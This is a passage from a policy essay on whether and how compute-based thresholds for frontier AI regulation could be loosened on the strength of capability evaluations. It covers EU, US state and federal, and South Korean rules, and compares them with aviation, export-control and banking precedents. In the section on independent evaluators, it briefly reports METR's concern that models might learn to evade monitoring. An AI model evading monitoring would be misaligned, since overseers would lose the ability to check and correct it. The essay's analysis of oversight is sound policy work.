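Regulators would also have to keep the same reference model long enough to detect cumulative gains. If each new model were allowed to be 5 per cent more capable than the one before, the tenth could be 63 per cent more capable than the original, even though every comparison had looked harmless. OpenAI raised a similar concern about a series of minor gains in biology.

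The comparison should be based on dangerous skills rather than the general benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, since a model with modest general ability might still be unusually good at chemistry.

Under these conditions, comparison could justify exempting many older or smaller models above a compute threshold, which would remove much of the unnecessary burden as more models exceed it. But comparison can't clear the most capable model, because no stronger model has been in use long enough for anyone to know what harm it does.

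### Better tests, independent testers and follow-up

For frontier models, regulators would first need to know how often their tests miss a dangerous capability. Researchers could estimate this by training hidden skills into models and counting how many the evaluators find. If they found 27 out of 30, the estimated catch rate would be 90 per cent, but sampling error would leave a range of roughly 73 to 98 per cent, which includes the 84 per cent break-even. Even 90 out of 100 would leave the lower end at about 82 per cent, so a convincing study would need well over 100 hidden skills. These skills would also have to resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training, which might be easier or harder to find.

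Laboratory trials would have to be larger too. If about 6.6 per cent of unaided novices succeed, a trial would need roughly 700 participants to have an 84 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is more than four times the number in the 2025 trial. Researchers could manage with fewer participants by giving them more time, because more of them would finish.

Evaluators should be free to report what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Before exempting a model, a regulator would need evaluators who could choose their own tests, publish an unfavourable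 conclusion and examine the company's internal systems. METR thinks access to those systems is necessary to check whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring.

After loosening a rule, the regulator would need to keep checking the model. It could limit access to vetted users at first, watch for misuse, and test the model again when new tools made it more capable. It should also decide beforehand which findings would lead it to restore the restrictions. Restoring them is feasible when a company runs the model on its own computers, but not when it has published the model's files, because nobody can recall the copies.

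Good follow-up can partly make up for an imperfect test. In the invented example, a clean result from the 70 per cent test left a 3.6 per cent chance of danger, which was too high because a mistake did 50 times as much harm as a restriction. If close monitoring let the regulator step in early and reduce that to 20 times as much harm, an exemption would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was below 5 per cent, so the same test result would be enough to loosen the rule.

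## What the compute-based laws provide and what has become of them

A regulator that trusts its tests still needs the legal power to act on them, and the EU's AI Act has the most detailed procedure for this. In the United States, the first two federal rules with compute thresholds ended before anyone adjusted them in response to test results, and the state laws that followed leave most changes to legislatures.

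### Who falls under the European threshold

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a model enters this category in either of two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this if the model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users.

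Because the presumption is rebuttable, a company above the threshold can still argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

### How a company contests the classification

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notification may include arguments for an exemption. To get one, the company must show that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

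The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say companies should send benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises them to describe the model's design and size, how they selected and processed the training data, and which tools the model will use. The burden of proof is on the company, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case to make than one with a model at 5 × 10^26.

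The timing makes this harder because the Commission expects compute estimates in advance, so a company may have to notify it before there is a model to test. The company's best evidence then is a forecast from smaller models, and evaluations of the finished model may come months later.

The comparison with the most advanced models also applies at the time a company notifies the Commission. This helps a company whose new model is already behind its competitors' models much more than one whose model was among the best at notification and has since fallen behind.

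Evidence about specific dangers counts for little. One of the world's best models at mathematics and programming still has high-impact capabilities, even if its developer has excellent evidence that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon or attack a network. Under the guidelines, a company may argue that such a model presents no systemic risk, but it can't base the argument on safeguards, and the guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

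The law firm DLA Piper points out that a company may have to show that various unexpected abilities have not appeared and will not appear, which is difficult. It also describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary. The Commission decides how good the evidence must be and which models count as the most advanced.

Before rejecting a company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. But neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' account of the procedure sets a deadline for the decision, and the duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the company. The Commission can reverse an exemption that was based on misleading information, and it can still designate the model later on other grounds.

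### A second hearing for some models only

Article 52 also lets a company ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only if the Commission itself designated the model for having equivalent capabilities or impact. The company must wait six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

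If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the company could first ask for a reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission then took three months to confirm the designation, the company could next ask on 1 June 2028, 15 months after the original decision, by which time it might have replaced the model.

A company whose model crossed the compute threshold has no equivalent right. If it made no argument when it notified the Commission, or the Commission rejected its argument, Article 52 gives it no express way to submit better evidence later. It can challenge a rejection in the EU courts, but they review whether the decision was lawful when the Commission made it, so new test results are of little help.

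This is a serious gap for anyone who defends the threshold as a first filter. The Commission designates a model only after examining it, and that model's developer can later ask for a reassessment. But a model above 10^25 FLOP may be in the category only because of its compute, and its developer has to argue against its inclusion at the start, when the evidence is weakest. Legislators could close the gap by extending the right of reassessment to every model in the category, but they did not do so when they amended the Act in 2026.

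No company is publicly known to have won an exemption, though this may be because none has applied rather than because the Commission has refused any. To win one, a company has to argue that its new model is clearly worse than its competitors' best models, and even then it would escape only the duties specific to systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category, subject to trade secrets. Outsiders could compare that list with independent compute estimates. A model missing from the list despite a high enough estimate might be exempt, or the estimate might be wrong.

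### Lighter duties under the Code of Practice

A company can get some relief even if its model stays in the category. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets companies treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, such as an earlier one that passed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and must not differ in ways likely to increase the risk. The company must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two.

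If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators. The company compares the model with a known one itself and justifies the comparison in its report to the AI Office, so it doesn't have to wait for a decision. Such comparison is the method that works best for models behind the frontier. No other provision in the European system so directly turns a reassuring assessment of one model into lighter duties for another.

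The Code relaxes security differently. Its commitment to protect a model against theft doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Guarding a weaker model does little good when thieves can get a stronger one free. But the downloadable model may itself be dangerous, in which case the duty lapses because a dangerous model is already public.

Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has refused to sign and X signed only the safety chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply, and should expect more scrutiny from the AI Office. The Commission may revise or withdraw its guidelines in response to experience, new technology or court rulings, according to the same overview.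 The Commission could therefore ask for less evidence, or clearer evidence, without new legislation.

### The power to change the European number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the measure by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

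The Commission's power to move the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold itself has no expiry date, so if legislators ended the power and did nothing else, the threshold would stay at 10^25 until they passed a new law.

The Commission has been considering a change since at least the spring of 2025. After DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost far less than its rivals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. His reasons for changing it were that many models had probably crossed it and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first reason favors raising the threshold,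 while the second favors lowering it.

That October, in a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues proposed a system for adjusting the threshold, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text in force after the July 2026 amendments.

If the Commission raised the threshold, for example to 10^26 FLOP, outsiders might struggle to tell why. Out-Law observed that a higher threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, a promise it made after criticism from US Vice President JD Vance and from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The Commission could describe the same decision as a technical update, a concession to industry or both. The technical explanation would be much more convincing if the Commission published an analysis of what models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP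 could and couldn't do.

The European Commission has already raised one of its compute figures. Its guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The draft it put out for consultation in April 2025 used 10^22. The Commission had raised the figure by July because the examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and non-profit groups and weren't typical of the models the law was meant to cover. This shows how quickly the Commission can change a number that appears only in guidelines, though the change wasn't based on how dangerous the models were.

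### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, was the first major revision of the AI Act. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category covering uses such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

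The duties attached to a compute figure have so far lasted better than those attached to particular uses, though that may have little to do with compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendments to problems such as missing technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. General-purpose models depend less on either, because the Commission supervises their developers directly and the Code of Practice substitutes for standards. The delay for high-risk systems is still a useful precedent because it shows that European legislators will relax a timetable when standards and national governments aren't ready, but the legislators did not claim that the systems had turned out to be safer than expected.

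The Commission used its new enforcement powers over general-purpose models within a month of gaining them in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models. The office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

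If the answers to these requests are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the result could support lighter duties as easily as a fine. It is doubtful that the office has enough staff to do this often. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

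### Two American rules that ended early

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Under the order, the thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly.

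The department never replaced them. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the regulation was final. The White House said that Biden's policy had burdened AI companies and threatened American leadership, and did not claim that the reports had shown the models to be safe.

The order lasted less than 15 months, but California, New York and Illinois kept its compute threshold, and South Korea uses the same number. The order's drafters intended the threshold as a placeholder and expected officials to replace it, but it became the usual American definition of a frontier model. A count of repealed rules would miss this form of permanence.

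The other rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, limited exports of AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model). The Biden administration published it in January 2025, during its last week in office. For many destination countries, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as unpublished models that were weaker than the best published one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved, without a new decision by officials.

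Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Most of the objections concerned chips, but the control on model weights was dropped with the rest of the rule, so the control's self-adjusting threshold was never applied.

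### California's veto and its replacement

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence about AI systems, and he wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology. His concern about the threshold was that it might cover too little, and he cited no evaluation that had cleared the large models.

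Exactly a year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but made the duties lighter. Maldonado reports that its strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require audits or stop a company from releasing a model.

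Senate Bill 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider new technology, scientific work, and national and international standards, any of which could reflect evaluation results. It can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law.

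### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a model's release could have depended on its evaluation results. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The new version relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and Hochul presented it as a benchmark shared with California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

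The rewriting also changed which models the law covers. Maldonado reports that the amendments of March 2026 adopted California's wording, removed a minimum computing cost of $100 million, and stopped covering distilled models. Removing the minimum cost tightens the law, and more so over time, although dropping distilled models loosens it.

At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, the same money will buy 4.7 × 10^26 operations in 2027 and 1.6 × 10^27 in 2030. The original law would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million, even if its training compute was well above 10^26 operations. New York's legislators had written a threshold that would have risen in compute terms as chips improved, and they replaced it, perhaps without meaning to, with a fixed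 one.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 uses the same definition as California. California, New York and Illinois now share a compute threshold, which simplifies compliance for companies but could make the threshold harder to change. If one state raised it, developers would get little relief, since most large ones would still have to comply with the other two states' laws. Lowering it would also give up the consistency that New York had just rewritten its law to get.

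### Bills in Congress

Federal politicians have tried to loosen these state laws regardless of what any model could do. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

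Congress might also adopt a compute threshold. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would use the same 10^26 definition, Maldonado reports. Its effect on the rules in California, New York and Illinois would depend on whether the final text overrode them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing the system, or pay at least $1 million a day. Unusually, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

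The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, within about a year of enactment. Evaluators would gather evidence throughout the seven years, as a good sunset clause requires. But if Congress deadlocked, the testing programme would end on the same day as the restriction, and the government would lose its source of evidence. Congress had not passed the bill by October 2026.

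### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to report the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but a system must also meet conditions about how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. Because the threshold is set by decree, the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly.

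The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could prepare. This grace period loosens only enforcement, since the duties have formally applied from the start. The ministry set the period by the calendar, so it can end whether or not anyone has learned more about the systems. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations.

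### The changes and their stated causes

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties | Review, adjustment or expiry | What has changed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk category | 10^25 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission must amend the number when necessary | Nothing | None |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy | The Commission may revise them | Raised from 10^22 in the draft | Smaller examples were untypical research models |
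| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Reports on training, security and tests | The Commerce Department was to replace the numbers | Revoked in January 2025 | Burden on companies, US leadership |
| US export rule | 10^26, rising with open models | Licence to export unpublished weights | Automatic adjustment | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Burden, innovation, foreign relations |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety plans, shutdown, audits | A state agency could update the number from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Model size a poor guide to danger |
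| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety plans, incident reports | Yearly recommendation from 2027 | Nothing | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans, incident reports | Yearly report by a state office | Rewritten in March 2026 | Consistency with California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Safety requirements for frontier developers | The legislature can amend it | Nothing | None |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Would add a federal definition | Still a draft | Not enacted | None |
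| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Federal testing before release | Expires after seven years unless renewed | Not enacted | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with other conditions | Risk management and reporting | The government can amend the decree | No fines for at least a year | Time for companies to prepare |

The table contains six changes, counting the veto, and officials cited no capability evaluation result for any of them. Four were political. The revocation of Biden's order and the withdrawal of the export rule followed a change of government, and the California veto and the New York rewrite resulted from bargaining between governors, legislators and companies. The other two, the new figure in the EU guidelines and South Korea's grace period, were administrative.

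The California veto could reasonably count as technical rather than political, since Newsom gave a technical reason for it. There would then be three political changes and still none based on evaluations.

Only one of the six changes, the removal of Executive Order 14110, affected a rule that was already in operation. Officials withdrew the export rule before companies had to comply, Newsom stopped SB 1047 from becoming law, and New York rewrote its act before it took effect. The Commission changed its figure during a consultation, and South Korea announced its grace period before its law began. These cases show that compute rules are easy to weaken while they are new, but they provide much less evidence about what happens to a rule once officials and companies have got used to it.

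### Why three years is a short record

Biden's order was issued three years before October 2026, but most of the rules have applied for much less time. The order lasted about 1.2 years, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have also applied for about 1.2 years. The California and South Korean laws have each been in force for about 0.8 years. Added together, these periods give about four years of experience.

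Suppose a rule had a 20 per cent chance each year of being loosened because of evaluation results. The chance of seeing no such case in four years would be 0.8^4, or 41 per cent, so the record is quite consistent with loosening once every five years on average. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, the figure would be about 6 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against evaluation results quickly loosening compute rules, but it doesn't show whether they will do so slowly or never.

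The cases aren't independent either, because one administration ended both federal rules, and New York and Illinois copied California. A different election result in 2024 might have left both federal rules in place, and there would now be stronger evidence that interim rules last.

California's first reassessment is due by 1 January 2027. A recommendation to keep the 10^26 threshold for consistency with other states would suggest that it has become fixed. If the department instead compared what models above and below the threshold could do, the legislature would have evidence to act on, and its response would be a better sign than the recommendation of whether the rule will be loosened. South Korea's ministry may have to decide at about the same time whether to extend its grace period, which would test whether temporary relief can become permanent.

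In Europe, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to DLA Piper. Many of these models are now far behind the frontier, and their developers may withdraw them, comply, or ask the Commission for relief. If the Commission removes old models from the category because better ones exist, the threshold will have loosened through obsolescence. If it lightened the duties on a recent model after independent tests of its dangerous capabilities, that would be the first real example of the loosening that defenders of these laws have promised. A published refusal that gave reasons would be almost as useful, because other companies would learn what evidence had been missing.

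The Commission could also change the threshold itself at any time. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a general review by August 2029, the month the Commission's power to amend the threshold comes up for renewal.

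## What happened to precautionary rules in other fields

The compute laws are too new to show how precautionary rules change over time, but other fields have precautionary rules that are decades old. Each case below resembles the compute laws because lawmakers or officials either set a numerical threshold or restricted something and promised to review the restriction when they knew more.

### Gene splicing

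In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists to put off two kinds of experiment. Researchers had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Although nobody had shown that it could happen, Berg's group feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread.

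The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with containment matched to the suspected danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines based on that agreement in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned six kinds of experiment.

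Scientists soon had evidence about the risk. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections concluded that inserting genes could not turn K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by putting the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

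NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted roughly a third of experiments. A second revision a year later moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level of containment. In 1982 NIH replaced the remaining bans with a requirement for prior approval. The guidelines still exist but are much less strict than they were in 1976.

The director of NIH could make these changes himself, after consulting an advisory committee and the public, because the guidelines were a condition of funding and not a statute. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have made the rules law, but passed none.

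The historian Susan Wright doubts that evidence alone explains why the rules were loosened. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that participants at the Falmouth meeting answered a narrow question about epidemics but left others open, such as the danger to laboratory workers, while scientists and a young biotechnology industry pressed for looser rules. Pressure and evidence may both have mattered, since the scientists who wanted looser rules also had an experiment that could have weakened their case.

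### Twin-engine airliners

From 1953, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed the plane could fly on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and a plane that lost one over the ocean needed somewhere to land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved far more reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, for airlines and aircraft that qualified. It has allowed even longer limits since 2007, and in 2011 it approved Boeing's 777 for 330 minutes.

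To qualify, a type of aircraft had to show a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight across all the airlines that used it. The limits were about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. If one engine has already stopped, the chance that the other stops before the plane lands is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the flying time:

120 minutes: 0.00005 × 2 hours = 1 in 10,000

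180 minutes: 0.00002 × 3 hours = about 1 in 17,000

330 minutes: 0.00001 × 5.5 hours = about 1 in 18,000

So the FAA nearly tripled the permitted distance while the danger it was guarding against fell. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. A careless mechanic could damage both, so the rules also discourage airlines from having one person do the same job on both engines during the same maintenance visit.

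The FAA counted engine shutdowns because crashes were too rare, and waiting for both engines to fail on the same flight would have given the agency almost no data for decades. It generally wanted about 250,000 engine-hours of experience before granting an extension. At the highest shutdown rate permitted for 120-minute approval, that would produce 12 or 13 shutdowns, which is enough for a rough estimate.

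In 1995 the FAA went further and let the 777 fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service. The agency relied on tests, including 3,000 simulated flights on a ground rig and 1,000 flight cycles in the air. It knew which failures to test for from ten years of records on earlier twin-engine jets. AI regulators would have to rely on tests without such records.

### Export limits on fast computers

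The closest parallel to a compute threshold is the limit on how fast a computer American companies could export without a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces this limit from 1992, when it was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measured a computer's speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations, but the two thresholds aged in much the same way.

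The government feared that China, Russia and others would use fast computers to design weapons. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, with a separate limit for each. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had these limits:

| Date | Limit for exports without a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
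| 1999 | 12,300 and 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 and 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |
| 2016 | 12.5, up from 8.0 |
| 2017 | 16 |
| 2023 | 70, up from 29 |

Some of the limits took effect months after they were announced. The limit rose 974-fold from 1992 to 2002, doubling about once a year. An ordinary new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

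Older computers remained as useful for weapons after faster ones became ordinary. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. A computer that fast needed a licence in 1992 but not after the 1994 change. By then, the government was less able to stop anyone from getting one.

Commercial products directly determined some of the new limits. A popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors ran at 190,000 MTOPS, and the limit adopted in 2002 was exactly high enough to let companies sell it. By 2023, 32-socket servers were again approaching the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 weighted teraflops, which the participating governments expected to leave room for a few years' growth. The bureau, which runs US export controls,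 predicted no change in the number of licence applications, so by that measure the rule was no looser. The limit had only risen along with the performance of ordinary machines, as a relative threshold would have done automatically.

### What Congress added

The executive branch could raise these limits without new legislation, but Congress required it to explain why. After American computers were found at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute, Congress tightened the rules for Tier 3 in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of every sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the sale needed a licence if any of several departments objected within ten days.

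The president could raise the notification level, but first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. He then had to wait six months. The waiting period for the first increase under these rules ended on 1 February 2000, and the Clinton administration announced the next increase the same day. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days that October.

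Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) thought the evidence offered for this loosening was poor. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes two presidential reports that dealt with only some military uses and did not explain how the uses they identified would affect US security. The reports relied on a 1998 study whose authors said that neither they nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could make good use of the machines.

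The reports also did not address clusters. Anyone could link cheap, uncontrolled computers into a system running at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. GAO called the controls ineffective for this reason. Better algorithms undermine a compute threshold in a similar way, though they reduce the computing power needed, while a cluster still supplies it by combining smaller machines.

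The reports did not improve. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked for a more thorough analysis of the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and IT World Canada reported that GAO thought the government had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry. GAO again found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the justification did not fully meet the law's requirements. The limit rose each time anyway, which suggests that requiring evidence before loosening a rule does little if nobody can reject the evidence.

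The procedure has lasted longer than any of the numbers. President Clinton recommended in January 2001 that Congress repeal it, but an attempt to do so failed in the House by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. More than 25 years after the law passed, the Commerce Department still had to send Congress a report and wait 60 days before the 2023 increase.

### Changing the unit, and drawing a new line

A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments described MTOPS as a poor basis for export controls, but the government didn't replace it until April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated systems built from cheap processors much like specialised scientific machines. The new formula multiplies calculations per second by 0.9 for vector processors,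 which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others.

So the government took a decade to replace the unit, and changed the number six times in the meantime. While preparing the new rule, the bureau also noticed a provision that still used 500 MTOPS, which officials had repeatedly overlooked when they raised the main limit. Replacing training compute with a capability score would probably involve similar delays and oversights, especially where several laws refer to the same threshold.

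Under the same system of controls, governments have loosened restrictions on other products because of test results. They had restricted certain fluorine-based seals and gaskets because they thought the fluorine made them unusually resistant to heat and chemicals. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), "after much testing, this has proven not to be the case", so the governments removed these products from the list. The same rule also raised the computer limit from 8.0 to 12.5. Laboratory tests could show whether the seals resisted heat, but not what a foreign government would do with a faster computer.

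The government raised the old computer limit five months after it had imposed a new limit on AI chips. In October 2022, it began restricting China's access to chips above specified performance levels, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Regulators might treat AI models the same way, exempting general-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP from precautionary rules while adding a stricter rule for models that are good at biology or cyberattacks.

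The government has since relaxed the chip rules in part. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which they previously refused by default. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to check that the chips perform as the exporter states, but the test does not assess how dangerous they would be in Chinese hands.

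### Banks just below the line

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on US bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks near that size complained that they were being regulated like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little danger to the financial system. The banks had a reasonable case, and even Barney Frank, one of the two politicians the Act is named after, thought $50 billion was too low.

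In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The US economy had grown by about 37 per cent in cash terms since 2010, so keeping pace with growth would have raised the threshold only to about $70 billion. Congress went further because it judged that medium-sized banks were not dangerous, a view the banks had lobbied for. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but it loosened many of those rules in 2019.

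SVB had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. They then guaranteed all its deposits under an exception for systemic risk, although its assets were below the threshold Congress had set to identify systemic risk.

The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023, led by its vice-chair Michael Barr, blamed SVB's managers first and its supervisors second. It also concluded that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which might have forced the bank to act. GAO's preliminary review, published the same month, emphasised the bank's risky strategy and the regulators' slow response.

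The old rules might have failed too. SVB lost money on its bonds because interest rates rose, but the Federal Reserve's main 2022 stress test for large banks was based on falling rates. A bank could have passed that test and still been exposed to the risk that destroyed SVB. Similarly, an AI model exempted because it passed a fixed set of tests could still pose a danger that the tests didn't cover.

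### How companies left the systemic list

Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can designate companies other than banks as systemically important. The council must reconsider each designation at least once a year. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a similar periodic review for a model above its compute threshold.

The council designated four companies, and all four had left the list by the end of 2018, in different ways:

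- GE Capital left in June 2016 after selling more than half its assets and cutting its short-term borrowing.
- MetLife went to court, and in March 2016 a judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into trouble.
- AIG left in September 2017, when the council voted six to three to release it.
- Prudential left in October 2018, although it had grown since its designation.

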